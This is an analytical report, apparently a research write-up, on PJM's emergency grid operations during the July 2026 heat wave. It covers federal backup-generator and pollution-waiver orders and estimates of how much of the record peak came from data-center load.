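At 5:18 pm, PJM issued a maximum generation action, which let dispatchers use the emergency output that the alert had told operators to prepare. It also let PJM ask its members and neighboring grids for emergency power, which can set the market price. PJM hasn't said whether it bought any. The message appears under a heading for alerts in the log, but it is labeled an action in its own text and in Dajewski's slides.

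**At 5:32 pm,** PJM warned utilities in the same two regions that it might have to move data centers and other large customers to their own generators. PJM had announced on June 29 that it was seeking federal permission for this. Under the manual, the warning normally comes after "deploy all resources", but PJM sent it four minutes before that step. The manual allows dispatchers to issue steps together when conditions worsen quickly.

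At **5:36 pm**, PJM issued a "deploy all resources" order, which is for emergencies that develop too fast for dispatchers to call up plants one by one. Plants that could start within 30 minutes had to do so immediately, and slower ones had to call PJM first. PJM also moves reserve duties to plants in other zones, so that those in the affected area can use all their capacity to supply customers. PJM's *Posting 105321* (2026), the original message, matches the log on the times and zones. The log lists this single order twice.

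This order could have had only a small effect on demand response. By 5:36 pm PJM had already called every load management customer, and only emergency customers on 60 or 120 minutes' notice had not yet reached their deadlines. Most of the benefit must have come from power plants, and PJM hasn't published how much output they added.

PJM changed from a capacity action to a transmission action within 18 minutes, which fits that evening's problems. It had lost generators and could not bring in enough power from the west to replace them in the three zones.

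**At 6:00 pm**, PJM began transmission loading relief, the procedure for cutting trades that load AP South. The log has further entries at 8 and 9 pm and lists all three as "Level 0", while Dajewski's slides show level 5A. The two are probably compatible. Level 0 is NERC's code for relief that has ended, and the log runs to late July, so it may show only the final status of each entry.

PJM ended its measures roughly in order of severity. It canceled the backup-generator warning at 8:20 pm and then lifted one step every ten minutes until it released emergency demand response at 9 pm. The remaining customers could resume normal electricity use at 9:30 pm. Most had cut their use for at least four hours, and those on the longest notice for eight.

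Fifteen minutes after that release, according to the log, PJM and New York shared 136 MW of reserves following the loss of 816 MW at Oswego, in New York. They shared reserves again at 11:51 pm, when a 900 MW unit was lost at Bruce, a nuclear plant in Ontario.

### July 3 to 5

On July 3, PJM had called on all its pre-emergency demand response by 1 pm, and it called on emergency demand response at 2 pm. All reductions were due by 4 pm, compared with 7 pm the day before. PJM wanted to increase reserves for the evening peak, according to the American Public Power Association. The early start made the event longer for customers on 60 minutes' notice, who had to keep their use down from noon until 9 pm. Customers in emergency demand response could stop at 8:45 pm.

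The evening steps on July 3 were all aimed at voltage and transmission:

- At 5:03 pm, PJM issued a local maximum generation action for BGE, Pepco and Dominion. This was the transmission version, whereas the action on July 2 had been for a capacity shortage across two regions.
- At 5:05 pm, it issued another heavy-load voltage action for all of PJM, which lasted until 8:15 pm.
- At 5:22 pm, it issued a backup-generator warning for Dominion alone. It canceled both this warning and the local generation action at 7:50 pm, half an hour earlier than it had canceled the first of its measures on July 2.

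Transmission loading relief also started about five hours earlier, at 12:57 pm. Dajewski's slides show levels 3A and 5A for this later period. Level 3A affects only non-firm trades.

PJM issued a load management alert for possible trouble in the same three zones on July 4, but it did not call on customers to reduce load. That morning it shared 183 MW of reserves with New York after the loss of a 1,200 MW connection at Astoria, in New York City. The last measure on AP South was 26 minutes of loading relief on the evening of July 5. The maintenance recall ended at 7 am on July 6.

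### What PJM did not use

PJM's log lists no voltage reduction, backup-generator action or order to cut off customers. It also lists no manual load dump warning, so PJM never reached EEA3. Hanson likewise reports that PJM avoided customer blackouts. The log doesn't list a public appeal to save electricity either, and PJM's dispatchers would have posted one on the same website.

A voltage reduction might have helped less than planners once assumed. PJM's older rule of thumb was that it would lower load by 1.7%, or about 2,750 MW at the July 2 peak. In recent tests, load fell by 0.7% across PJM. At the July 2 peak, that would have been about 1,130 MW, less than a fifth of the reduction demand response providers expected to deliver.

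PJM also did not call a "synchronized reserve event" during the heat wave. In such an event, plants that are running but holding some output in reserve must release it within minutes, usually after a sudden loss of supply. The log lists two such events in July, on the 21st and 22nd. The generators that tripped around 5 pm on July 2 therefore probably did not cause a single, very large loss of supply, or PJM had enough other supply to cover it.

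Utilities did have plans ready for local outages. The log lists 67 post-contingency local load relief warnings between June 30 and July 5, one fewer than Dajewski's count for the week. There were 28 on July 2 and 19 on July 3. For each warning, PJM and the utility plan how they would bring the equipment back within its limits. If no other remedy is available, the utility selects customers to cut off and prepares to do so with minimal delay.

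Such a plan normally takes effect only if the failure happens, but there is an exception when a single failure could set off a chain of others. If PJM calculates that a failure would push some equipment to 115% of its highest emergency rating, it simulates losing that equipment too, and then whatever overloads next, up to five pieces. If the simulated failures keep spreading, PJM orders utilities to cut off customers before anything has failed. The log contains no such order.

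AP South has a stricter rule because exceeding its limit could destabilize a wide area. If the flow stays above the final limit for five minutes, PJM warns utilities to prepare to cut off customers. After 25 minutes it orders them to do so, leaving five minutes to bring the flow back down. PJM normally operates to a lower limit to avoid reaching that point. The log has no such warning, so the flow probably never stayed above the final limit for five minutes.

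### Why plants faced no shortage penalties

Plants and demand response providers that receive capacity payments must deliver in a shortage. PJM enforces this during "performance assessment intervals", five-minute periods in which it compares what each one delivered with what it owed. Those that fall short pay penalties, and PJM distributes the money to those that delivered more than they owed.

Under Manual 13, the capacity version of "deploy all resources", a voltage reduction and a manual load dump start these intervals automatically. A maximum generation action, a voltage reduction warning and a manual load dump warning start them only if PJM is also short of primary reserves, which can respond within ten minutes. Calls for demand response do not start them, even with an EEA2.

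PJM declared no intervals on July 2 or 3. Its reserve shortages never coincided with a maximum generation action. The July 2 action ran from 5:18 to 8:40 pm, but the only reserve shortage PJM reported that day was around 11:45 am. PJM had also been short of reserves on the evening of July 1, when no maximum generation action was in force.

The 5:36 pm order to deploy all resources did not start any penalty intervals because PJM issued the transmission version. In the manual version that took effect on June 24, PJM added a note saying that none of the transmission steps trigger penalty intervals or energy emergency levels, and removed references to those triggers from the transmission section. A June 4 draft by PJM (2026) had given July 23 as the effective date.

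If PJM had kept to that date, the old wording would still have applied on July 2, and the order might have exposed plants in the three zones to penalties for almost three hours. This is uncertain because the detailed rules are in PJM's capacity market manual, and the note may only have clarified them. The reason for the distinction is that a plant can be running as promised while the lines around it are full. But it also means PJM can order every plant in an area to run at full output without penalizing those that fail to start.

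Owners of the plants that were out of service on July 2 and 3 therefore paid no such penalties. They still had a reason to get the plants running, because an owner who had sold a plant's output in the day-ahead market before it broke down had to buy that power back at the real-time price, which reached about $1,870 per MWh.

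## Were data centers switched to backup generators?

PJM did not order any data centers onto backup generators in early July 2026. The US Energy Department had authorized it to do so on June 30, and on July 2 and 3 PJM warned utilities that it might use that authority. *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders* (Hoplamazian, 2026) reports PJM's statement that it required no data center or other large customer to switch. Dajewski and PJM's log both list the warnings but no order to switch.

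PJM's statement covers only compulsory switches, so some data centers may have run their generators on those days as paid demand response or by their own choice.

### Section 202(c)

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935, lets the Energy Secretary order temporary changes to the electricity system in an emergency, such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of power plants. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) counts 39 events since 2000 in which the Energy Department used this power, 23 of them related to weather. Since 2015, the law has also let these orders override environmental rules. An order that does so can last up to 90 days before renewal, may apply only in the hours when it is necessary, and must keep environmental harm as low as practicable.

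Using the law to run customers' backup generators is new. On January 22, 2026, as Winter Storm Fern approached, Energy Secretary Chris Wright wrote to grid operators nationwide that he would issue orders to run them, but only if the grid's own generators were insufficient and only for customers that were not critical facilities.

In September 2026 a federal appeals court struck down a 202(c) order that had kept a Michigan coal plant from retiring. The court ruled that the law covers only reliability risks that need an immediate response from the Energy Department. The ruling probably doesn't threaten the heat-wave orders, which last a few days and which PJM itself requested.

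### The terms of the backup-generator order

PJM applied on June 27. The Department of Energy issued Order No. 202-26-33 on June 30, effective from 11:59 pm that day until 11:59 pm on July 3 (*Federal Power Act Section 202(c)*, 2026). The department then extended it to the end of July 7, a day longer than PJM had requested.

The extension, the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026), allows PJM to direct backup generators to run "as a last resort" before it declares an EEA3 or during one. An EEA3 is the level at which customers are about to lose power. The order covers diesel generators, batteries and any other backup source. It exempts those that serve critical needs, including defense sites, hospitals, 911 call centers, air traffic control, water treatment and natural gas pipelines. PJM must notify the department within a day of any use and list every generator it called on.

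The 50 MW threshold in some accounts comes from PJM's application, *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (Bryson, 2026). The application defines large loads to "include, but not be limited to" data centers and other sites with a peak of at least 50 MW at each connection point. Neither the operative paragraphs of the extension nor the main paragraph of the original order contains a threshold, so a 30 MW data center was not clearly exempt. Bryson, who heads PJM's operations, wrote that PJM included the figure to give affected customers notice and might change it in later requests.

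The order's wording also does not clearly fit the events of July 2 and 3. The extension's main paragraph mentions only an EEA3, which it explains as "before firm load interruption", though Bryson had asked for authority that also covered local emergencies and violations of the limits on interfaces such as AP South. Dajewski lists both backup-generator warnings as transmission-security steps, which do not come with energy emergency levels such as an EEA3. PJM evidently read the extension as including transmission emergencies, but it never ordered a switch, so that reading was not tested.

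### How an order would reach a data center

Attachment O of Manual 13, which took effect on June 24, sets out the procedure. It applies only while a federal order is in force. PJM does not contact data centers itself:

1. PJM calls the affected transmission owners, the utilities that own the high-voltage lines, and tells them how many megawatts have to move to backup power.
2. The transmission owners pass this on to the local distribution companies and electricity suppliers.
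3. Those companies tell the data centers, which have to be running on their own generators within 15 minutes of PJM's call.

The 15 minutes start when PJM issues an "action". In July, PJM issued only a "warning", which goes down the same chain so that data centers can prepare and transmission owners can report how much load could switch in time. When PJM issues an action, it also warns utilities to prepare to cut off other customers.

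PJM would allocate the reductions in grid demand differently depending on the problem. In a supply shortage, it uses all the available backup in the zones that are short before turning to other zones. In a transmission emergency, it chooses locations by how much a reduction there would relieve the overloaded lines. On July 2, that would probably have meant data centers in northern Virginia. After a transmission emergency, PJM reconnects the data centers in steps, because reconnecting them all at once could upset the balance between supply and demand.

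It is less clear what would happen if a data center refused. Under earlier wording, shown in a June markup by PJM, utilities were to disconnect large customers, either remotely or by sending staff to open the equipment by hand. The final version has utilities "support communication" instead. Three days after that version took effect, Bryson asked the department to clarify that utilities could disconnect large loads. The extension requires the generators to run once PJM calls on them and lets PJM enlist utilities to carry this out, but it does not mention disconnection.

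The amount of power that could switch to backup generators is also unknown, and PJM does not appear to have published a total. In April, PJM (2026) asked how many megawatts in each zone could switch and how quickly, with answers due by May 12. It planned a drill for May 19. Duquesne Light, the Pittsburgh utility, proposed adding a table of these amounts to the manual, but PJM declined because it expected the amounts to change with every event.

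### How close PJM came

In *Request for Extension of Existing Emergency Order No. 202-26-33*, Bresler (2026), PJM's chief operating officer, told the department on July 3 that PJM had been "close to having to trigger the backup generator emergency action" the evening before, "if certain system contingencies were to have arisen". A contingency is the failure of something like a power line or a large plant.

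The extension leaves out that condition and describes the situation on July 2 as having "nearly compelled" PJM to use the generators. Bresler's version is more reliable because it comes from the company that was running the grid. The department also misreported PJM's July 4 forecast from the same letter, giving it as about 140,000 MW instead of Bresler's 148,725 MW.

### Why some reports said data centers had to switch

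Part of the confusion comes from the word "order". Wright signed a binding order that requires backup generators to run, but only if PJM calls on them. TechRadar's *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* omits this condition and reports that Wright "has ordered large data centers to switch". The article later describes data centers as having permission to disconnect. It also presents an order for Duke Energy in the Carolinas as a similar measure, although the passage it quotes is about letting Duke's own power plants exceed their pollution limits.

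*Heatwaves Push US To Use Emergency Energy Backups* (Kenney, 2026) makes a different mistake. It objects to emergency power going to data centers, and its full headline says they are getting "priority". Under the order, data centers would have given up grid power so that other customers could use it. Their generators normally supply only their own sites.

Other reports were accurate. DiGangi wrote on July 2 that PJM had approval to curtail data centers "as a last resort", and *Extreme heat drives record demand threat* (Betz, 2026) described an authority that "could temporarily reduce" power use at some of them.

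An incident later in July may have added to the confusion. Hoplamazian reports that a group of data centers in northern Virginia abruptly switched from the grid to backup power, which removed about 3% of demand and changed the grid's frequency. PJM had not ordered the switch. When that much load disappears at once, generators briefly produce too much power and speed up, so an uncoordinated switch can cause trouble even when supply is short.

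### Data centers in demand response

Data centers can also sign up for demand response, like any other customer, and may meet their commitment by starting a generator. Any data center enrolled in load management had to cut its use of grid power on July 2 and 3. Dajewski breaks down the expected reductions by notice period but not by customer type, so the data centers' share is unknown.

| Why a data center might use its generators | Who decides | Payment | In July 2026 |
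| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand response | The data center enrolls; PJM calls on it | Capacity and energy payments | PJM called on all enrolled customers on July 2 and 3 |
| Backup-generator order | PJM, with federal authority | No capacity payment; the owner may be able to recover costs | PJM issued warnings only |
| Trouble on the grid | The data center or its automatic equipment | None | A group in northern Virginia switched later in the month |

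The pollution rules differ too. A generator in demand response has to stay within its permit, but the limits on its operating hours would not apply under the federal order.

### The pollution waiver for power plants

The Department of Energy's other order of June 30, No. 202-26-32, covers power plants that supply the grid. PJM did use this order, which let listed plants keep running after they reached the limits in their environmental permits. It took effect at the same time as the backup-generator order, and on July 2 the department extended it to the end of July 6. PJM kept revising the list of units, including at 5:15 pm on July 2, during that evening's emergency.

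The table compares this waiver with the one for the mid-July heat wave, using figures from Dajewski's July slides and *July Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026).

| | Plants | Units | Capacity (GW) | Hours above permit limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early July: covered by the waiver | 51 | 594 | about 20.4 | – |
| Early July: ran above permit limits | 17 | 94 | about 3.25 | 1,107 |
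| Mid-July: covered by the waiver | 58 | 609 | about 25.3 | – |
| Mid-July: ran above permit limits | 20 | 23 | about 5.47 | 692 |

In early July, plants used the waiver for about 16% of the capacity it covered. If the hours are a total for all 94 units, the units ran above their limits for an average of about 12 hours each. At full output, units of average size would have produced about 38,000 MWh in that time, as much as a 320 MW plant produces in five days. PJM has not published how much of the 3.25 GW was running above its limits at the July 2 peak, so the waiver could have contributed anywhere from nothing to 3.25 GW that evening.

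Fewer but much larger units used the mid-July waiver, and the same calculation gives about 165,000 MWh. Plants may therefore have relied on the waiver more in the milder heat wave. PJM does not explain the difference.

PJM also had to report each day which units had used the waiver. PJM's *Daily Compliance Report* (2026) for July 6, the last day, lists two units, one at Cordova, Illinois, for 24 hours and one at the Wagner plant near Baltimore for one hour.

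### Other backup-generator orders in 2026

PJM received its first order of this kind on January 26, during Winter Storm Fern. Utility Dive reported that the department extended it to February 2. *Manual 13, Emergency Operations* (Dajewski, 2026) confirms that PJM did not need it. From mid-July, PJM asked for backup generators and the pollution waiver in a single order.

| Order | Issued | In force until | What it covers | PJM's use of backup generators |
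| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 202-26-06 | January 26 | February 2, as extended | Backup generators | None |
| 202-26-23 | May 18 | May 20 | Backup generators | None |
| 202-26-33 | June 30 | July 7, as extended | Backup generators | None; warnings on July 2 and 3 |
| 202-26-35 | July 14 | July 21 | Backup generators and pollution waiver | None; no warnings |
| 202-26-41 | September 1 | September 8 | Backup generators and pollution waiver | None reported |

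The American Public Power Association reported that backup generation was used outside PJM in February, when the department issued three emergency orders for Florida during a cold spell. But in October, the Congressional Research Service called the extent of actual use "unclear".

### The dispute over backup diesel

The Energy Department argues that "tens of gigawatts" of backup generation around the country go largely unused while grid operators face possible blackouts. TechRadar puts the national total at 35 GW. Neither figure measures how much PJM could have obtained within 15 minutes around Washington and in Virginia. Data centers also install spare generators in case some fail to start, so the generators' total capacity can be well above the load the data centers would take off the grid.

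Permits normally limit how many hours a year these generators may run, but Dajewski told PJM's members in June that hours run under a federal order would not count toward the limit. Diesel generators can also run out of fuel if trucks don't replenish what is stored on site. Running out was probably not a risk on July 2, when the warning lasted less than three hours, but it could be in an emergency that lasted several days.

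Air pollution is the main objection. The Center for Progressive Reform's *PJM Emergency Energy Generation Order Request for Eastern U.S. Heatwave* (2026) describes most of the generators as "Tier 2" diesels, which meet an older and looser federal emissions standard. Diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, which form smog in hot sunlight, so a heat wave is a bad time to run the generators. According to a January Inside Climate News report, reposted as e-mc2.gr's *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators*, environmentalists in Virginia were worried about pollution that residents and regulators might not fully know about.

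Before the department issued the order, the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, wrote that generators could run without time limits or the usual environmental protections. The final terms are narrower, allowing generators to run only when PJM calls on them in an emergency and requiring their owners to continue monitoring, reporting and record-keeping as far as feasible. If PJM does wait until the last moment before a blackout, the extra pollution may also be smaller than it seems, because customers with generators would start them anyway if the power went out.

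The group has a stronger point about permits. Maryland exempts backup generators from the fuller review that power plants face, partly because it expects them to run rarely. That reasoning would no longer hold if emergency use became routine, but so far it has not. PJM obtained the authority five times between January and September 2026, with no reported use.

It is also not settled who would pay. The order allows owners to seek to recover their costs through electricity rates, which could pass those costs to other customers. But it doesn't allow the generators to be treated as capacity, so a data center would get no capacity payment for switching, unlike one in demand response. Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, told Hoplamazian that the orders were "probably a win-win", because running generators may cost data centers money but helps them avoid outages and bad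 publicity.

The Center for Progressive Reform, a critic of their position, reports that the data center industry and Virginia, where the industry is most concentrated, want to keep backup generation as an option. Junbo Zhao, an engineer at Dartmouth, told Hoplamazian that generators were not a long-term solution and that data centers and grid operators needed to coordinate better.

PJM has since proposed calling on some data centers much earlier in an emergency. According to Hoplamazian, large customers that had not brought their own power supply to the grid would have to switch to backup generators or reduce their use when PJM told them to. Power Magazine reports that this step would come before pre-emergency demand response, so new large customers would have to act before existing ones. The change could make generator use far more common, since PJM could have called on those data centers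 first on many of the days it has activated demand response since 2025.

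## How much of the peak came from data centers?

Data centers probably drew between 9,400 and 11,000 MW at the July 2 peak, or 6 to 7% of PJM's metered load. Roughly 2,300 to 4,000 MW of that had been added since the summer of 2024. These are estimates, because PJM's reviews of the heat wave do not break down load by customer type and a search found no measured figure for the whole territory.

Without any data centers, demand before paid reductions would have stayed far below the 2006 record. Without their growth since 2024, it would probably have fallen short too, but by much less. The heat was just as necessary, because in ordinary summer weather the peak would have been about 9,000 MW below the record even with every data center running.

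### What utilities have measured

The best measurements are from July 2025. They appear in a report on forecast accuracy that PJM (2026) published in May:

| Zone | PJM's forecast for July 2025 (MW) | Actual July peak (MW) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dominion | 4,970 | 5,563 |
| AEP | 1,761 | 1,726 |
| ComEd (Chicago) | 546 | 623 |
| PSEG (New Jersey) | 289 | 255 |
| Others | 169 | No figures |
| Total | 7,735 | 8,167 |

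Load was 432 MW higher than PJM had forecast, mainly because Dominion's data centers drew 593 MW more than expected.

The actual figures come from utilities' reports to PJM and are incomplete. For example, PPL in Pennsylvania and Rappahannock Electric Cooperative in Virginia supplied no history, and PJM withholds the figure for BGE because it would reveal a single customer's load. Small data centers that utilities treat as ordinary commercial customers are probably also missing. *Data Center Accuracy Report* (Boyd, 2026) cautions that the older forecasts used for comparison may include more than data centers.

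Maryland's consumer advocate asked PJM whether all utilities meter these customers the same way and whether the figures are for the hour of PJM's own peak (Sussler, 2026, *Questions for PJM Subject Matter Experts*). If the zones' figures are for different hours, the total is too high. The error should be small, though, because data-center load varies little from hour to hour.

The only measurements for 2026 are partial and come from Virginia. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton 2026), a joint PJM and Dominion presentation, puts data-center load at 27% of the Dominion zone's previous record peak. If that record is the 25,168 MW of February 9, 2026, data centers drew about 6,800 MW. The slides also list the highest load in four data-center clusters: 4,248 MW in Loudoun County, 2,186 MW in Prince William County, 519 MW around Mecklenburg and 384 MW east of Richmond. These add up to 7,337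 MW, but the clusters did not all peak at the same time, and other data centers lie outside them.

The July accident that switched data centers in northern Virginia to backup power gave a nearly direct measurement of their load. At 7:56 am on July 22, a conductor pulled loose on a 230-kilovolt line, and the voltage dropped each time automatic equipment tried to reconnect it. Load in the Dominion zone fell from 17,448 to 13,579 MW within about a minute, so data centers in Loudoun and Prince William counties must have been drawing around 3,900 MW. Their total load was probably higher, since some will have stayed on the grid.

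### An estimate for July 2

Projecting the 2025 total to 2026 requires a growth rate, which two forecasts help estimate. Dominion Energy's *Data Center Forecasting* projects that billing demand from the company's data-center customers will rise from 4,149 MW in 2025 to 4,753 MW in 2026 (14.6%). PJM's forecast puts the Dominion zone at 61.6% of all data-center load in the summer of 2026, down from 68.1% of the measured load in 2025, partly because the forecast includes utilities that supplied no historical data.

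| Method | Data-center load, July 2026 (MW) | Growth since summer 2024 (MW) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low: the 2025 total grows by 14.6% everywhere | 9,350 | 2,300 |
| Middle: Dominion's 5,563 MW grows by 14.6% and is 61.6% of the total | 10,350 | 3,300 |
| High: Dominion's load is 6,800 MW and is 61.6% of the total | 11,050 | 4,000 |

The growth column assumes that data centers drew about 7,050 MW in the summer of 2024. That figure is the 2025 total scaled back by the growth in Dominion Energy's series, which lists 3,584 MW for 2024. If data center demand grew faster in Ohio or Illinois than in Virginia that year, the 2024 total was lower than this estimate, and growth since then was higher than the column shows.

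Metered data-center load on July 2 may have been below these estimates because some data centers were probably being paid to cut their power use through demand response. Those cuts don't affect comparisons with unrestricted demand. PJM plans to publish its accuracy report every May, so the 2027 edition should contain utilities' figures for summer 2026.

None of these figures separates artificial intelligence from other computing. NERC's draft definition of a "computational load site" covers AI, cryptocurrency mining, and ordinary software and online services. In 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, Dominion Energy's data centers already had a billing demand of 2,767 MW, or 58% of the company's projection for 2026. Those same buildings may run AI today, so this percentage does not give a reliable estimate of AI's share of demand.

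### How PJM forecasts data-center load

PJM's main forecasting model uses weather, economic data and the efficiency of appliances. None of these would predict a cluster of new data centers in one county, so PJM handles data centers separately. Mooney (2026), in *2026 PJM Long-Term Load Forecast*, describes the steps for a zone that already has them:

1. PJM subtracts the data centers' hourly load from the zone's past load, and their monthly use from its commercial electricity sales.
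2. It fits the model to what is left and forecasts that part.
3. It adds all the data-center load it expects in each future year, including load from data centers that already exist.

Without the subtraction, PJM would count some growth twice, because the model would extend the past growth of data centers into the future and PJM would then add new data centers to that forecast.

Mooney (2026), in *Incorporating Data Center Loads in PJM Long-Term Load Forecast*, works through an example with invented numbers. Data center load in a zone grows from almost nothing to 100 MW between 2021 and 2025, and PJM expects it to reach 150 MW in 2026 and 550 MW in 2031. A straight trend line through the zone's past load, including data centers, would already include about 115 MW of data center load in 2026 and 240 MW in 2031, leaving 35 MW and 310 MW above the trend.

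PJM's forecast lists both the total data-center load and the amount above the trend. For the example's first year, the total in Table B-9b is 150 MW, and the amount above the trend in Table B-9 is 35 MW. Mistaking the B-9 figure for the total would leave out more than three-quarters of that year's data-center load.

PJM adjusts utilities' load requests before adding them to its forecast. *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2025) lists a 70% utilization rate, which means PJM assumes that a finished data center draws 70% of the capacity it requested unless the utility has data showing otherwise. PJM also assumes that a data center takes at least 36 months to reach that level. A 100 MW request therefore becomes 70 MW after three years, and about 23 MW after one year if the load rises evenly.

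Developers ask for more capacity than they use because they need room for servers they will install later and for the moments when everything runs at once. Blackwell (2026), who heads Dominion's data center practice, lists service contracts for 9.8 GW of connected capacity in July 2025, when the company's data center load at the system peak was about 4 GW. That is 41% of the contracted capacity, well below PJM's 70%, presumably because many sites were still filling up. Including projects under construction and in engineering studies, the contracts came to 47 GW, but Dominion forecasts only 16.6 GW of demand by 2046.

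If a project has no firm commitment, PJM also leaves it out of most utilities' forecasts until 2030, then counts it at half or less. According to Modo Energy's *Data centers define PJM's 2046 load forecast*, utilities asked for about 60 GW for 2030 and PJM accepted 34 GW. The stricter vetting also lowered the forecast for summer 2026. The American Public Power Association reports that PJM cut its peak forecast by 0.7%, or about 1,100 MW, because of large loads.

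The largest figures cited for data center demand are requests for power. *Large Load Forecasting for Outage Scheduling* (Ghosh, 2026) puts Dominion's queue of requests at about 70 GW, nearly three times the zone's record peak. Most of those data centers do not exist yet, so the figure is of almost no use for estimating how much data centers added to demand on July 2.

Data center demand has also grown little so far compared with PJM's forecast. In an August filing, PJM forecast that peak demand would rise by about 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for roughly 30 GW, Power Magazine reports. By the estimates above, only 8 to 13% of those 30 GW had been added by July 2026, a third of the way through the period.

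PJM commissioned the consultancy Charles River Associates to check its data-center forecasts. *Charles River Associates Review of Data Center Forecast Methodology* (Stover and Patria, 2026) outlines an independent hourly forecast for 2027 to 2047, so it does not cover the July 2026 peak.

### Dominion and the rest of PJM

The effect of data centers is easier to see in the Dominion zone than in PJM's total. This table uses weather-normalized peaks, which estimate demand in an ordinary summer. They come from PJM's *Summer 2021 Weather Normalized RTO Coincident Peaks* (2021) and its later lists (PJM 2023, 2024, 2025). The zone figures are for the hour of PJM's peak, so they add up to the total.

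| Summer | Dominion (MW) | All other zones (MW) | PJM total (MW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 19,448 | 129,114 | 148,562 |
| 2023 | 21,200 | 127,459 | 148,659 |
| 2024 | 22,356 | 130,448 | 152,804 |
| 2025 | 22,700 | 131,170 | 153,870 |

From 2021 to 2023, PJM's total rose by only 97 MW. Dominion's peak rose by 1,752 MW, or 9%, while the other zones together fell by 1,655 MW. The Chicago zone accounted for 1,570 MW of that drop. Data centers were therefore adding load quickly in Virginia while PJM's total stayed nearly flat.

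Data centers account for much of Dominion's increase, but the exact share is uncertain. Billing demand from Dominion Energy's data center customers rose by 881 MW between 2021 and 2023, about half the increase in the zone's peak. Electric cooperatives such as NOVEC, in the Virginia suburbs of Washington, also serve data centers in the zone. Those data centers probably accounted for around 1,500 MW in 2025, the difference between the zone's 5,563 MW of data center demand and the 4 GW that Blackwell gives for Dominion's own customers. Growth at the cooperatives could explain a good part of the other half of the increase.

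The pattern changed after 2023. PJM's normalized peak rose by 4,144 MW in a single year, with increases in 19 of the 22 zones. Data centers are concentrated in a few zones, so they cannot explain an increase that widespread. FirstEnergy's Ohio zone rose by 658 MW that year, although PJM forecast only 56 MW of large new load there for 2025. Part of the increase may come from changes in PJM's model, which it re-estimates every year.

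Between 2024 and 2025, the Dominion zone's normalized peak rose by 344 MW, less than the 565 MW increase in billing demand that Dominion Energy forecast for the data centers it serves. Either other customers in the zone used less or the normalized figures are too rough to show a single year's growth.

PJM does not appear to have published a normalized peak for summer 2026. PJM's *2025/2026 DY Winter Peak for 2027/2028 WPL Calculation* gives the latest seasonal value for Dominion, 24,370 MW in the winter of 2025/26. This value does not extend the summer series, because electric heating replaces air conditioning in winter. Dominion's highest metered load in summer 2026 was 25,192 MW, on July 3.

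### Load at equal heat

Comparing two equally hot days is another way to separate growth from weather. The June 2025 heat wave was about 2°F milder than July 2, 2026, which makes July 1, 2026 a better match. PJM did not use load management on July 1, so the metered load of 161.6 GW was close to what customers wanted to use. The final unrestricted peak for June 23, 2025 was 160.6 GW, so demand at about the same temperature had grown by roughly 1 GW in a year.

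That is slightly less than the estimated 1.2 to 2.9 GW of data center growth over the same year. If both figures are right, demand from all other customers was flat or falling.

But the comparison is too rough to establish that. Load in early July rose by about 2.5 GW per degree, so rounding temperatures to whole degrees can introduce an error as large as the growth. Humidity and the heat of the previous days also affect load. In the Dominion zone, load differed by 1,006 MW between two days at 13°F, January 30 and February 9, 2026. The second heat wave of July 2026 isn't a clean comparison either, because Dajewski lists wildfire smoke among the influences on load that week.

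Energy GPS argues that rising peaks are "not just weather" and cites metered summer peaks of 147.8 GW in 2022, 152.6 GW in 2024, 160.2 GW in 2025 and 162.2 GW in 2026. Underlying demand has risen, but more slowly than the metered peaks. Between 2024 and 2025, the metered peak rose by 7.6 GW and the weather-normalized peak by only 1.1 GW, so hotter weather probably caused most of the increase.

### Constant load and the shape of the peak

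Most of a data center's power goes to its servers, which run day and night. Its cooling equipment uses more power in hot weather, but its total load changes far less over a day than a home's does. A data center that draws 100 MW at 6 pm draws nearly as much at 4 am, so it adds about the same amount to demand throughout the day.

Air conditioning causes PJM's summer peak in demand. The metered peak rose from 144.2 GW on June 29 to 162.2 GW on July 2. Almost none of that 18 GW increase can have come from data centers, because they do not grow noticeably in three days.

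The same data centers are therefore a larger share of load in mild weather or early in the day. On the morning of July 22, just before the line fault, PJM's load was 99,984 MW. The middle estimate of 10,350 MW would have been about 10% of load then, compared with just over 6% on the evening of July 2.

Holidays make little difference to data center load either. On Saturday, July 4, load in the Dominion zone reached 24,846 MW, only 1.4% below its July 3 record, although many offices were closed. Air conditioning also kept load high, since it was 99°F there, and the gap would have been larger if demand response hadn't lowered the July 3 figure.

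PJM forecasts that peak and average load will rise by almost the same amount over the next decade, as one would expect if the added load were constant. In its January report, PJM expects the summer peak to rise by 65,733 MW from 2026 to 2036. Its forecast of annual energy use implies that average load will rise by about 66,000 MW.

### Would July 2 have passed the record without data centers?

This table subtracts data-center load from demand before paid reductions. The two right-hand columns show the result if customers delivered all the reductions their providers expected or two-thirds of them. The 2006 record is 165,563 MW.

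| Load removed | Amount (MW) | Demand if all reductions were real (MW) | Demand if two-thirds were real (MW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 168,158 | 166,141 |
| Growth since 2024, low estimate | 2,300 | 165,858 | 163,841 |
| Growth since 2024, middle estimate | 3,300 | 164,858 | 162,841 |
| Growth since 2024, high estimate | 4,000 | 164,158 | 162,141 |
| All data centers, low estimate | 9,350 | 158,808 | 156,791 |
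| All data centers, high estimate | 11,050 | 157,108 | 155,091 |

Without any data centers, demand would have been at least 6,700 MW below the record. The size of that gap depends on the estimates, but the conclusion that demand would have been below the record does not, because PJM's preliminary figure beat the record by 2,595 MW and the July 22 accident alone took about 3,900 MW of data-center load off the grid. The 2006 record also includes some data centers, but probably few. Those served by Dominion Energy had a billing demand of only 462 MW as late as 2013.

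Removing only the data center growth since 2024 gives a closer result. Demand still passes the record by 295 MW if that growth was only 2,300 MW and customers delivered every expected megawatt of demand response. It falls short in the other cases, and in all cases against the 2006 figure that includes demand response, 166,929 MW.

Subtracting data centers' demand from the peak leaves out two side effects. Without data centers, electricity would have been cheaper, so other customers might have used a little more. Lines would also have lost less power as heat, which would have lowered demand. Both effects are probably too small to matter except in the closest case.

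### Data centers or heat?

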